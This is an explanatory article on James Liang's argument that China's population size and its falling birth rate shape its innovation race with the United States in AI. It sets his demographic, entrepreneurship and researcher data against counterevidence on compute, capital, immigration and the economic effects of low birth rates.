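# James Liang on population, AI and the China–US innovation race

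## Who James Liang is and the population figures behind his argument

James Liang (Liang Jianzhang) is a Chinese businessman and economist. He co-founded the travel company Ctrip, now Trip.com Group, and chairs it. He also researches the links between population and innovation at Peking University. Since 2012 he has publicly criticised China's limits on births, and he now campaigns for the state to pay parents.

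Liang argues that a country's capacity to innovate, in AI as in other fields, depends largely on how many educated young people it has and how well they are connected to each other and to the rest of the world. On this view, China's size gives it an advantage over the United States for another 10 to 20 years, after which its falling births will weaken it. "We need more people to innovate," he said in an interview reported in *China’s birth rate just hit its lowest point since 1949* (Gordon, 2026).

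### Career and interests

Liang first trained as a computer scientist, earning a master's degree from the Georgia Institute of Technology, and spent most of the 1990s at the software company Oracle in the United States and China. In 1999 he and three partners founded Ctrip. According to *梁建章*, his author page at the Chinese business outlet Caixin, he was chief executive from 2000 to 2006 and has chaired the board since 2003. He ran the company again from 2013 to 2016.

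Between those two spells he took a doctorate in economics at Stanford, completed in 2011 under the labour economist Edward Lazear, with a dissertation on human capital and entrepreneurship. He is now Research Professor of Applied Economics at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management and a co-founder of the YuWa Population Research Institute, according to *James Liang*, a biography from the University of Hong Kong (HKU). He and his colleagues publish reports and policy proposals through YuWa, a think tank. He also writes a column for Caixin on population and the economy. The introduction to a Caixin interview, *AI时代，人口规模还重要吗？* (2026) ("Does population size still matter in the age of AI?"), describes him as possibly the Chinese entrepreneur most preoccupied with population.

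In the spring of 2022, Liang published several articles arguing that overly strict COVID controls could do more harm to the economy and life expectancy than the virus. Censors removed the articles, and the social media platform Weibo suspended his account, which had about 817,000 followers.

Liang also has a commercial stake in some of what he recommends. Trip.com makes its money when people travel, so it gains from foreign visitors and holidays and loses from closed borders. In a December 2025 column that Caixin summarises, he proposed to ease China's rat race with "four mores and one less": more foreign visitors, more cash payments, more children, more holidays and fewer exams. The conflict of interest bears mainly on his claim that openness to foreigners raises innovation, and much less on his case for more births, since children born now won't be booking flights for many years.

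### Main books

Liang has written on population for both Chinese and English readers. The main titles, in order:

- *Too Many People in China?* (2012), which Liang and Li published as *中国人太多了吗?*, is an attack on the premise of the one-child policy. Li Jianxin, the co-author, is a demographer. A speaker's biography from the travel-industry publisher Skift describes the subject as the policy's impact and the harm that demographic change does to China's economy.
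- *The Demographics of Innovation* (2018) carries the thesis in its subtitle, *Why Demographics is a Key to the Innovation Race*. What appears to be a Chinese edition, *人口創新力* (2024), is blunter: population is the factor that finally determines innovation, and no country in modern economic history has had its growth capped by a shortage of resources.
- *After Immortality* (2020) is a novel about a dystopian society that has to decide whether people should live for ever.
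- *Population Strategies*, in print by mid-2023, covers the effects of population on the wider economy as well as on innovation.
- *Innovationism* (2025) turns the economics into a philosophy. Liang (2025), in *Innovationism*, argues that as AI takes over most jobs, people will find the meaning of life in innovation and in what they pass on to later generations. He also offers a formula for national innovation capacity and a forecast of the technology contest between China and the United States.

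### Fertility rate and replacement level

Two measures of births are easy to confuse. The crude birth rate is the number of births in a year per 1,000 people. It falls when a population gets older, even if women of a given age have as many children as before. The total fertility rate (hereafter "fertility rate") removes that effect. It is the number of children a woman would have over her life if, at each age, she had children at the rate for women of that age in a given year.

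*Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026) gives provisional American birth rates for 2025 by the mother's age. Per 1,000 women, there were 0.1 births at ages 10–14, 11.7 at 15–19, 52.2 at 20–24, 85.6 at 25–29, 96.2 at 30–34, 55.1 at 35–39, 12.8 at 40–44 and 1.1 from 45 on. These add up to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each age band, so at these rates 1,000 women passing through all of them would have 5 × 314.8 = 1,574 children, or 1.57 each. The Wall Street Journal reached the same figure from the same data, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

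Replacement level is the fertility rate that keeps a population stable without migration, about 2.1. It is slightly above 2 because a few more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. Dividing a country's rate by 2.1 roughly gives each generation's size relative to its parents'. At 1.57 the next generation is about three quarters as large, and at 0.98 it is a little under half as large.

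This measure falls when women postpone having children, even if they have those children later. Liang (2026), in *中国如何维持800万的出生人口？* ("How can China maintain 8 million births?"), reports that the average age at which Chinese women have their first child rose from 24.3 in 2006 to 26.9 in 2016 and 28.63 in 2024. He lists this as one of the factors lowering the fertility rate. Delay may therefore explain part of today's very low figure, though a delay this long probably also means that some of the births never happen.

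### From birth limits to payments for births

China began to restrict births in the early 1970s, when its fertility rate was above 5, and pursued a nationwide one-child policy from 1980. By Liang's account, the rate had fallen to about replacement level by 1991, more than two decades before the policy ended. On 29 October 2015 the Communist Party leadership announced a general two-child limit, to take effect on 1 January 2016. *直面人口危机，期盼“生”态重建* (2016), a book review in a Chinese science journal, describes this as the biggest change in population policy since 1980 and attributes it to pressure from inside and outside the system. The limit rose to three children in 2021. Despite the looser rules, births have fallen every year since 2017 except 2024. Since 2025 the state has paid a childcare subsidy with a national base rate of 3,600 yuan (roughly $530) a year for each child under three, according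 to the pseudonymous essayist 防冷涂的蜡 (2026), in *低生育率背后，藏着人类最成功的一次经济革命*. Liang considers the subsidy far too small.

### China and the United States in 2025

Both governments publish official figures for population, births and age. China's come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The bureau counted 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, so the population fell by 3.39 million. The bureau's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026), which covers a separate survey of 20.52 million people, gives almost the same share of people aged 65 and over as the first communiqué.

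The U.S. population and age figures come from the Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). These are estimates too. The bureau starts from the 2020 census, adds births, subtracts deaths and adjusts for migration. Its earlier release, *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), gives the population change over the year. The number of births is provisional, but Hamilton and colleagues had 99.95% of the records.

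China's fertility rate is less certain, because the statistics bureau's communiqué gives only a crude birth rate and others have to estimate the fertility rate. Liang puts it at about 0.98, which fits his rule of thumb that a fertility rate of 1.0 now produces about 8 million births. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *China’s population decline accelerates as births hit modern era low in 2025* (2026) gives 0.96. The difference is too small to affect his argument.

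| 2025 | China | United States | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,404.89 million (end of year) | 341.78 million (1 July) | Official estimates |
| Change over a year | −3.39 million | +1.8 million | Official estimates; the US year runs from July to July |
| Births | 7.92 million | 3.61 million | Official; US figure provisional |
| Births per 1,000 people | 5.63 | about 10.6 | China official; US calculated from the rows above |
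| Fertility rate | about 0.98 (Liang) or 0.96 (Caixin Global) | 1.57 | China unofficial estimates; US calculated from official birth rates |
| Aged 65 and over | 15.9% | 18.9% | Official; US share calculated from official counts |

China's population lead over the United States is proportionally smaller in younger groups. China has 4.1 times as many people, at least 3.2 times as many children (230 million under 16, compared with 72 million under 18 in the United States), and only 2.2 times as many births.

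As the last row shows, China still has a smaller share of people over 65 than the United States. It will become the older of the two because its young population is shrinking much faster. The Census Bureau expects the American share to reach 23.4% only by 2060, according to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *US Census Bureau Releases ‘An Aging World 2025’ Report* (2026). In China, the number of people over 60 rose by 13 million in 2025 alone, while the working-age population, which China defines as ages 16 to 59, fell by 6.6 million to 851 million. Those figures are from BOFIT's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

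US fertility is also below replacement level, and most of the country's population growth comes from immigration. The Texas Tribune reports that net immigration fell from 2.7 million to 1.3 million in a year, and that the Census Bureau projects it could drop to 321,000 in 2026. Without those 1.3 million immigrants, the population gain of 1.8 million would have been only about half a million. According to BOFIT, migration barely affects China's total. The American advantage in these figures thus depends partly on immigration policy, which can change much faster than a birth rate.

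China's decline is recent and steep. Births fell by 46% in six years, from 14.7 million in 2019. According to figures collected by Caixin Global, the population shrank by 2.08 million in 2023, 1.39 million in 2024 and 3.39 million in 2025. Gordon cites projections that it will fall below 1.25 billion by mid-century.

Births are falling partly because China has fewer potential mothers. Liang projects their number by moving the women counted in the 2020 census forward in age, ignoring deaths. The number of women of childbearing age (15 to 49) falls from 322 million in 2020 to 306 million in 2025. Women aged 20 to 39, who have most of the children, go from 187 million in 2020 to 173 million in 2025 and 152 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is close to certain because all of these women are already alive. Births would therefore keep falling for some years even if the fertility rate stopped falling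 today, and Liang calculates that China needs a rate above 1.1 just to stay at 8 million births a year.

Even if births held steady at 8 million a year, Liang reckons they could sustain only about 40% of China's present population. That looks a little low, because with a life expectancy of around 79, that many births would eventually support some 630 million people, or 45%. Either way, the adjustment would take most of a lifetime. The long slide in births began in 2017, and children born that year will not turn 22 until 2039. Until then, China's universities and companies can draw on the larger generations born before them.

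## Liang's case: China's size helps it now and falling births will hurt it later

Liang compares a country to a brain. A brain's abilities depend on how many neurons it has and, more importantly, on how many connections they make. He thinks a nation's capacity to innovate depends in the same way on its talented people and the exchanges between them. He explained this in June 2026 on the Analyse Podcast, a business and technology programme. CEOInterviews' *Innovation and Heritage Are the Same Coin with James Liang* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of the conversation.

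Liang's case combines three claims. The scale effect is that a larger connected population innovates more, because it has more talent, more exchange of ideas and a bigger market. The ageing effect is that an older population innovates less, partly because older people hold the senior posts and block the young. The mobility effect is that openness to foreign people, ideas and trade adds to a country's innovation. The conclusion of his 2018 book, *The Demographics of Innovation*, had listed only domestic factors, namely size, geographic concentration and age structure. Concentration fits under the scale effect because it makes exchange easier.

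### The scale effect

China's size did not always help it. In *Demographics and Innovation*, the second chapter of the 2018 book, Liang says that three hundred years ago China had the world's most advanced agriculture. It fed many more people than Europe did on roughly the same area of land, yet incomes stayed just above subsistence. This fits the English economist Thomas Malthus's theory that in farming societies any gain in income soon leads to more people to feed. People who spend all their effort getting food don't innovate, however many of them there are, so Liang expects the scale effect to start only once a country reaches about middle income. This condition lets his theory account for India, which has more people than China but is much poorer.

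Above that threshold, the first benefit of size is talent. Liang told Gordon that the number of people a country puts into research determines how many patents and how much know-how it produces. "By definition innovation cannot be planned," he said on the podcast. He argues that nobody knows where the next breakthrough will come from, so the country that can try the most paths at once has the best chance of finding the right one. He puts China's talent pool at three times America's and says that China already leads in more fields.

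China's size could give it a large advantage in innovation. Suppose 300 teams in China and 100 in the United States work independently on the same problem, and all are equally able and equally equipped. A Chinese team would get there first three times out of four. That advantage shrinks or disappears if the Chinese teams copy each other's approach or the American teams have much better equipment. Research spending is one reason to doubt that the teams are equal. The timeline attached to Caixin's *China’s Future Depends on More Babies and Open Borders* (2025), a column by Liang on that year's Nobel Prize in economics, shows that this spending rose from 1.9% of GDP in 2012 to 2.5% in 2022 in China, and from 2.7% to 3.4% in the United States, so China did not close the gap as a share of GDP.

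The second benefit is exchange. Liang points out that researchers deal with each other far more easily inside a large country than across borders. A population four times as large contains about sixteen times as many possible pairs of people, although each person can talk to only a tiny fraction of the others.

The third is the market. In a 2019 essay for the South China Morning Post, *US-China tech race could be decided by population management*, Liang noted that China had overtaken the United States in e-commerce by 2013, although the United States still had the larger retail market overall. He attributed China's e-commerce lead mostly to population, and added that Chinese companies therefore had more data to power their AI.

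Liang thinks innovation takes more than a large population. When the podcast's host asked whether the nation, the firm or the individual was the bottleneck for innovation, he chose the individual. Most innovators work hard for uncertain and modest rewards, he said, and many young people in Japan and China now prefer to "lie flat", a Chinese expression for opting out of the struggle for career and family.

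### Why size counts for more in digital technology

Thirty years ago, small and medium-sized countries produced world-leading companies. Liang cites Finland, with Nokia, and Japan. But search engines, the mobile internet and AI have come from the United States or China, and he gives two reasons. A company can copy a digital product at almost no cost, so the same development work earns much more in a large market. Users also contribute to the innovation. Each rare query typed into Google helps the company improve its search algorithm, whereas the buyer of a phone or a car contributes little to the next model. Liang says the same happens with AI and Trip.com's products.

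The second reason supports his case better. Cheap copying helps a company abroad as much as at home. Liang's column on the Nobel Prize, as Caixin summarises it, describes how Google first succeeded in the United States and then quickly dominated the global market. The advantage therefore depends on how many users a company can reach, and an American company with customers on every continent may reach more people than a Chinese one with 1.4 billion at home. China's population gives its companies an edge mainly where language, regulation or politics divides the world market.

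Liang's favourite recent success, the Chinese electric car, also doesn't fit this part of the theory well, because each car costs a lot to make. China's many engineers and large home market may well have contributed to its success, but copying at zero cost can't have helped much.

### The ageing effect

According to Liang, people are most likely to start a company or write an influential research paper at around 30. People in their forties and fifties do so much less often. An ageing country therefore has fewer people around 30, but he considers this the smaller part of the problem.

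The larger part is that in a company or an economy with many older people, the young wait longer for promotion to positions where they can make decisions. The people above them have settled habits and an interest in keeping things as they are, so even a young person with good ideas is, as Liang put it, "kind of blocked by the older folks". In another interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *James Liang on demography*, he added that older people vote much more than the young, so a country with many of them tends to adopt more conservative economic policies.

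His main example is Japan. In *Demographics and Entrepreneurship* (2014), Liang, Wang and Lazear compared the founding dates of the ten leading high-tech companies in Japan and the ten in the United States. Five of the American companies were founded after 1985, by people who were 28 on average. All the Japanese companies were at least 40 years old. Promotion in Japan had also slowed. In 1976, 32% of manager-grade workers were under 35, but by 1994 only 16% were.

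Yet Japan spent about 3% of its GDP on research, more than any other country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and it held plenty of patents. If Liang's account of Japan is right, ageing stopped the Japanese from building new companies around their inventions, but not from inventing things.

### The study of age and entrepreneurship

Liang wrote that paper with Hui Wang, a colleague at Peking University, and Edward Lazear, who had supervised his doctorate. It later appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* as Liang, Wang and Lazear (2018), and it is Liang's most rigorous evidence for the ageing effect. The paper begins with a model in which a person starts a business when an idea is worth more than their current wage. Apart from luck, the value of an idea rises with creativity, which they assume falls with age, and with business skill, which people acquire by holding responsible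 positions. How soon people get such positions depends on their rank, which the model defines as the share of the workforce younger than they are.

A worker's rank, the share of the workforce younger than they are, depends on how fast the population is growing or shrinking. It equals (e^(ra) − 1) / (e^r − 1), where *a* is the worker's age on a scale from 0 (age 20) to 1 (age 65) and *r* is the rate at which each generation is smaller than the one before it, which is negative if generations are growing. Estimates of *r* for 2010 are −2.18 in Uganda, where generations are growing fast, −0.10 in the United States and 0.22 in Japan. A 35-year-old, for whom *a* is one third, is therefore older than 58% of the workforce in Uganda, 34% in the United States and 31% in Japan, where more than two thirds of workers are ahead of them in seniority.

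One awkward implication is that a higher retirement age, a common remedy for a shrinking workforce, would keep the senior posts occupied for longer.

To test the model, Liang and colleagues used the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, a set of surveys on business activity. Their sample covers about 1.3 million people aged 20 to 64 in 82 countries between 2001 and 2010. They defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned and managed a business that was no more than 42 months old and paid wages. They then compared entrepreneurship rates across countries with different age structures.

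Their main estimate is that a median age 3.5 years lower (one standard deviation) goes with a rate of entrepreneurship 2.5 percentage points higher, which is large compared with the average rate of 6.1%. Based on age structure alone, the predicted rates are 2.3% for Japan, 3.7% for the United States and 12% for Uganda.

More surprisingly, people of the same age start fewer businesses in older countries. This holds for both 25-year-olds and 50-year-olds, and the difference is greatest for people in the middle of their working lives, as the model predicts. The country's age structure accounts for 23% of the variation in entrepreneurship between groups, a person's own age for only 9%, and the two together for 25%. So the low rate in older countries can't come only from having fewer young people, and something about living in an older country seems to make people of all ages less likely to start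 a business.

It is much less clear whether the queue for promotion is the cause. The authors acknowledge that they have no direct evidence, since the surveys did not record people's positions at work. The three-point gap in rank between an American and a Japanese 35-year-old also looks too small to explain why the estimated American rate is 61% higher.

The relationship holds after controlling for income per head, recent growth, education, the cost of starting a business and property rights, and when each country is compared only with itself over time. Reverse causation is unlikely, because today's entrepreneurs can't have changed the number of births decades ago. Among OECD countries, which are the more relevant comparison for China and the United States, the relationship is weaker, and in the data for 2010 alone it is not statistically significant.

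The study provides too little support for Liang's argument about AI. It measures how many people start businesses, and most new businesses have nothing to do with advanced technology. Uganda, for example, has a high rate but is not a contender in AI. The same pattern held among founders who planned to hire more than ten people or offer a new product, which partly answers this objection, but having such plans is very different from building a frontier AI model. There are so few leading AI companies that the average rate of business formation may be a poor guide to where they arise. The data also end in 2010, before the current AI wave. And because the study measures entrepreneurs as a share of the population, it does not test the scale effect. The findings make it plausible that China will found fewer companies per head as it ages, but going from there to losing an AI race is Liang's own extrapolation.

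### The mobility effect

In the 2019 essay, Liang called openness to foreign talent "the strongest advantage the US holds". He reported that non-citizens made up over 45% of American doctoral students in engineering and in computer and information sciences, and 35% in mathematics. He warned that President Trump's immigration restrictions risked throwing this advantage away.

Liang takes these shares as proof of a strong link between migration and innovation. They show that American research depends on foreigners, but not how much worse it would be without them, because universities would fill at least some of the places with Americans. Immigration still matters a good deal to the comparison between the two countries, because if the United States can recruit from the whole world, its own population is the wrong number to compare with China's.

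For China, Liang recommends easier visas and more immigration. In an interview with PhocusWire (2019), a travel-industry news site, he named four remedies for the coming slowdown: more exchange with other countries, higher fertility, more education and looser rules for household registration, which ties people's access to public services to their home district. By September 2025 China had visa-free arrangements with 75 countries. These make short trips easier, such as attending a conference or visiting a supplier, but his American evidence concerns students and researchers who stay for years.

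### The forecast from 2019 to 2026

Liang has predicted for at least seven years that China will do very well against the United States for 10 to 20 years and then weaken. The fullest version of this prediction is in the 2019 essay. He regards people aged 25 to 44 with a college degree as the strongest force for innovation, and he forecast that China would have more of them than the United States by 2028. China's number would keep growing for almost two decades and then fall sharply from around 2045. The United States would suffer less, because its birth rate was higher and it could attract immigrants. He concluded that population policy could determine the outcome of the technology race.

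The date of 2045 fits the births recorded since. Births in China dropped by almost half between 2019 and 2025, so the number of people turning 25 will drop just as steeply between 2044 and 2050, and immigration is the only policy that can now change that. Most of this drop in births happened after Liang wrote the essay, so the long-term half of his forecast looks stronger today than it did then.

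He has been less consistent about when the trouble starts. He told PhocusWire in 2019 that the Chinese workforce would become much older after 2030 and that economic growth might then slow, but also that the risks would take 20 years to emerge. The two dates may refer to different effects. The ageing effect depends on the ratio of old to young and could set in during the 2030s. The number of young graduates can keep rising until about 2045, because each new generation is better educated than the one it replaces. On this reading, China would have a growing number of young graduates in ageing organisations for a decade or more, and it is unclear from Liang's theory which effect would be stronger.

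Liang's end date for the period of Chinese strength has also moved later over time. Stanford APARC's *New Book Explores the Intersection of Demographic Shifts and Innovation* reports a talk in March 2021 in which he again gave China 10 to 20 years, and he repeated that range in 2026. The period ends between 2029 and 2039 if counted from 2019, but between 2036 and 2046 if counted from 2026, which makes the short-term half of the forecast hard to test.

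In October 2025 Liang and Huang Wenzheng applied the theory to the trade dispute. The occasion was a meeting of the Chinese and American leaders in Busan, South Korea, where the United States cancelled a 10% tariff and suspended another tariff for a year, while China suspended new export controls. Caixin's *How China’s Population Scale Is Helping It Win the Trade War* (2025) includes an AI-generated English digest of their essay. They attribute China's strength to a "population scale effect", which combines the number of people with the density and quality of the connections between them, across the country and between generations. They argue that China's many engineers explain its rapid progress in electronics, electric vehicles, radar and unmanned weapons. They concede that China lags in lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, but expect its engineers to overcome this. They also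 argue that its large home market lets China absorb the shock of American tariffs better than a smaller economy such as Japan could.

The example of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need, is less convincing. Liang and Huang attribute China's dominance to a complete supply chain and steady demand at home, but industrial policy and tolerance of pollution probably mattered too. Controlling a raw material is also different from being able to innovate.

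China had 17.5% of the world's people in 2024 but only 7.2% of its births. Its population was 50% larger than that of the West, which the authors define as the European Union and the five main English-speaking allies, yet they expected China and the West to have about the same number of births in 2025. If these proportions last, China's size advantage over the West will disappear within a lifetime. The authors propose large payments to parents to prevent this.

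By June 2026 Liang was describing himself on the podcast as "very bullish" on China in the medium term and "kind of bearish" over 20 years, when the small generations born in recent years will have grown up.

### Chips, export controls and cooperation

A social media post publicizing the podcast, reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, called population "the real China–US race, not chips". The phrase does not appear in Liang's answers. His interviewer, not Liang, said that the race depends largely on which population ages first, while introducing him to the audience in *Interview with James Liang on Demography and Innovation* (Bi, 2026).

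Liang is more moderate about chips. He agreed that they are a bottleneck for China, because the American chipmaker Nvidia has had 20 years to build its technology and the software and suppliers around it. He thinks the bottleneck is temporary, since no technology stands still for more than 10 or 20 years and China has enough researchers to look for alternatives.

For the same reason, he believes that American export controls on chips defeat their own purpose. If Nvidia could sell freely, Chinese companies would all buy its products, which would send money to the United States and keep the whole industry building on American technology for much longer. Under the controls, China has to develop an alternative.

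Liang does not conclude from this that China can manage alone. It has more researchers than the United States but is still small compared with the rest of the world, and it would be "a different story" if every other country blocked it. He wants both countries to stay as open as possible and to cooperate, which he thinks would benefit both. This fits the rest of his theory, in which every lost connection reduces innovation.

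He also claimed that a blockade by the United States would probably hurt the Americans more than the Chinese. Patent evidence suggests the opposite. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on American frontier technology, while American reliance on Chinese innovation is more limited. Patents record only part of what the two countries exchange, and lost chip sales do cost American companies money. But Liang puts the flow of ideas at the centre of innovation, and China seems to have more to lose there.

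## Does AI leadership still depend on the number of people?

At the end of 2026, China does not yet lead in AI. The strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Liang believes the country with more researchers explores more paths and finds the breakthroughs first, so by his reasoning China should be ahead. One reason it isn't is that its lead in researchers is probably smaller than he says. Another is that leadership in AI also takes chips, money and foreign talent.

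### How many researchers each country has

Liang said on the podcast that his threefold figure for China's talent came from "public numbers", but did not say which ones. The ratio depends on who is counted, because official statistics distinguish researchers from R&D personnel, a wider group that includes technicians and support staff. According to the OECD (2026), researchers make up 68% of R&D personnel on average across its members and the EU, but only 42% in China, the lowest share in its database. If Liang was counting all R&D personnel, and if the American share is close to the average, China has about 1.9 times as many researchers as the United States (3 × 0.42 ÷ 0.68).

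The two countries are closer still on other measures. Chinese universities awarded 53,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, and American universities awarded 45,000 in 2023, according to NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026), a report from the statistics office of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Hourihan, in *It's Official*, cites OECD estimates that China spent $1.03 trillion on research and development in 2024 and the United States spent $1.01 trillion.

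China is further ahead in scientific papers. NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise* reports that China published more than twice as many as the United States in 2023. A larger share of American papers are among the most-cited 1% (1.7%, against 1.3% of Chinese papers), but with twice the volume China would still have about 50% more papers in that group than the United States.

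The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. But many of them are beginners. Students make up 47% of China's AI researchers, compared with about 30% in the West.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, seems to contradict this by describing the United States as home to more AI talent than any other country, but its figures can't settle a comparison with China. ThePrint notes that they come from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI researchers outside China. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States and 50,460 in India, which comes second.

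The best evidence on elite researchers comes from NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, traced the education and employers of authors at the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist did the same in 2025 with a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives most of the earlier figures.

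| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| With a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half | about half |
| Chinese graduates who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

China overtook the United States on this measure only recently, and its lead in 2025 was about 16%. Even that may be too high. The Economist points out that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in secretive company labs and publish less. Liang is right that China has more researchers, but the two countries probably have similar numbers doing leading work in AI.

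### Compute and capital

The United States has a much clearer lead in compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. It also finds that American models generally take more computing power to train than Chinese ones.

The United States also had far more private investment in AI in 2025, at $285.9 billion against China's $12.4 billion, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. The true gap is smaller because these figures exclude Chinese state investment funds, as The Next Web (2026) points out.

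The same data show 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country. If age structure were the main influence on new companies, China should be doing better, because it has a smaller share of people over 65 than the United States. Even if the data miss many Chinese start-ups, access to capital seems to matter more than age structure at present.

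The number of AI models a country releases doesn't follow its population closely either. In 2025 American organisations released 50 of the models that the research group Epoch AI classes as notable, Chinese organisations released 30 and South Korean organisations released 5. Europe, which has more people than the United States, released 2. Liang could reply that borders and languages divide Europeans, so they don't form one connected population. South Korea is harder to explain, since it is fairly small and has one of the lowest birth rates in the world.

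The trend is more favourable to Liang's argument. On Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 and by only 39 in March 2026. China closed most of the gap despite having less compute, and its share of top researchers rose sharply over roughly the same years. China also has plenty of electricity for more data centres, which fits Liang's view that chips are a temporary bottleneck.

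In the long run, a larger population can also provide more money for compute. Weinberg, in *A U.S.-China tech tie is a big win for China*, argues that China doesn't need better technology than the United States, because a country with three times as many people and two thirds of the output per person has twice the economy. China could then outspend the United States on research without spending a larger share of its income. This may be the best version of the scale effect, but it holds only if Chinese output per person, now about a quarter of the American level, keeps catching up.

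### Immigration

American AI relies heavily on people who grew up in China. In The Economist's 2025 sample, about 35% of the authors at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, as many as had taken it in the United States. Those educated in China made up 11% of all authors in the sample. If they all worked in China instead, the American share would fall from 32% to 21% and the Chinese share would rise from 37% to 48%, more than twice the American share.

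So far, most of those who came have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only 10 had moved to Chinese ones. But one of the 10 was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. One returnee can start a leading company, so averages over thousands of researchers may miss what matters most.

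The bigger problem for the United States is that fewer researchers are arriving. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. China also trains more of its own researchers. The Hoover Institution looked at the 356 researchers who wrote the seven main papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and found that 53.5% of those with known affiliations had never worked or studied outside China.

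A model by the economists Klaus Desmet, Dávid Krisztián Nagy and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg (2018) suggests why this could help China. Firms in the model have more reason to innovate where their market is larger. When people can move freely, they go to rich countries, whose growing markets keep them ahead. When borders close, people stay where they are, and populous countries eventually innovate more than smaller countries, even those that start out richer. The South China Morning Post's *Why China holds the advantage over America even amid deglobalisation* applies this to the contest with the United States.

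The model supports Liang's scale effect, but only if migration is restricted. It also describes whole economies over long periods, so it is little help in predicting who will have the best AI model in 2030. Its main implication for AI is that whether China's size gives it an advantage may depend more on American immigration policy than on anything China does about births.

### Do fewer births slow innovation?

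*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026) is the most direct challenge to Liang's forecast for the 2040s. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu (a Nobel laureate) and David Autor, with two co-authors, find that places with lower birth rates later grew richer per worker. They think this is because a shortage of young workers pushes firms to adopt labour-saving technology.

Their main comparison covers 107 countries and uses the equation

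Δy = α + βb + γx.

Here Δy is the growth in log output per working-age adult from 1970 to 2020, b is the number of births per 100 people in 1950, and x stands for output per working-age adult and the numbers of younger and older adults, all measured in 1970. The 20-year gap matters because babies born in 1950 reached working age in 1970, and their parents could hardly have known how the economy would grow after that.

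The estimate of β is −0.23, with a standard error of 0.11. This means that one fewer birth per 100 people is associated with about 26% higher output per working-age adult after 50 years. One birth per 100 people is a big difference, about twice the fall in China's birth rate since 2019.

The paper repeats the test on 722 American commuting zones (local labour markets), using wages from 1960 to 2020. The same difference in birth rates was associated with wages about 16% higher.

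Total output did not change with the birth rate, so on average the gain per worker made up for the missing workers. But this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 22% lower total output to about 30% higher. A 22% loss would matter a great deal to a country competing for technological leadership.

The patent results fit the paper's explanation. In countries with lower birth rates, a larger share of patents came from labour-intensive industries and from computing and communications. Automation patents showed a similar but weaker pattern. Because these are shares of each country's patents, they show a change in what people invent, not necessarily more invention overall. Productivity and high-tech exports also rose more in countries with lower birth rates.

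The study used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effects of a smaller population from those of an older one, since civilian deaths fell on all ages and military deaths mostly on young men. In a sample of 31 countries, losing 1% of the population as soldiers was associated with income per head about 9% higher in 1985, and losing 1% as civilians with income about 4% lower. The military result contradicts Liang's ageing effect. The civilian result is consistent with his scale effect, but it was not statistically significant in the full sample. Both estimates are rough because countries that lost many civilians often also suffered occupation and destruction.

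Liang's study of entrepreneurship could still be right. Acemoglu and colleagues cite it and conclude that if older populations are less entrepreneurial, other effects outweigh this. An ageing country might start fewer companies while its existing firms automate faster.

The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts the paper's main result. When the paper controls for education, urbanisation and region together, the estimate for countries shrinks from −0.23 to −0.04 and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for commuting zones holds up better, at −0.07, but Smith suspects that it partly reflects talented people moving to cities such as Boston and San Francisco after 1970, which would raise wages there whatever the local birth rate had been.

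Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that China's future also lies outside the range of the data. Smith quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who calculates that a population with a fertility rate of 1.56 shrinks to about 40% of its size after a century, while one with a rate of 0.75 shrinks to 3.5%. China's rate, about 0.98, is closer to the second. Smith also cites a 2025 paper by Fumio Hayashi, which finds that lower birth rates help economic growth when fertility is above replacement level and harm it when fertility is below. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that Hayashi's result depends on the choice of sample and method.

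Even a firm result for countries and regions wouldn't settle what happens to frontier research, because comparing countries can't reveal a slowdown that affects them all. A country short of young workers can buy robots invented elsewhere, and the authors expect most of the response to come from adopting technology. In many economic models of growth, researchers produce new ideas that then spread, so long-run progress depends on the number of researchers in the world. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a recent model of this kind, in which faster population growth normally raises productivity growth but strong research can outweigh a falling population.

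This defence also weakens Liang's argument, because if ideas spread easily between countries, China can use ideas from abroad and its own births matter less to its technology. If ideas mostly stay in the country that produced them, countries with fewer births should have fallen behind, and Acemoglu and colleagues find no sign of that so far. Liang's position therefore holds only if ideas spread slowly enough for national population to matter, and if the damage appears only at birth rates lower than those in the historical data.

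### Can AI replace the missing researchers?

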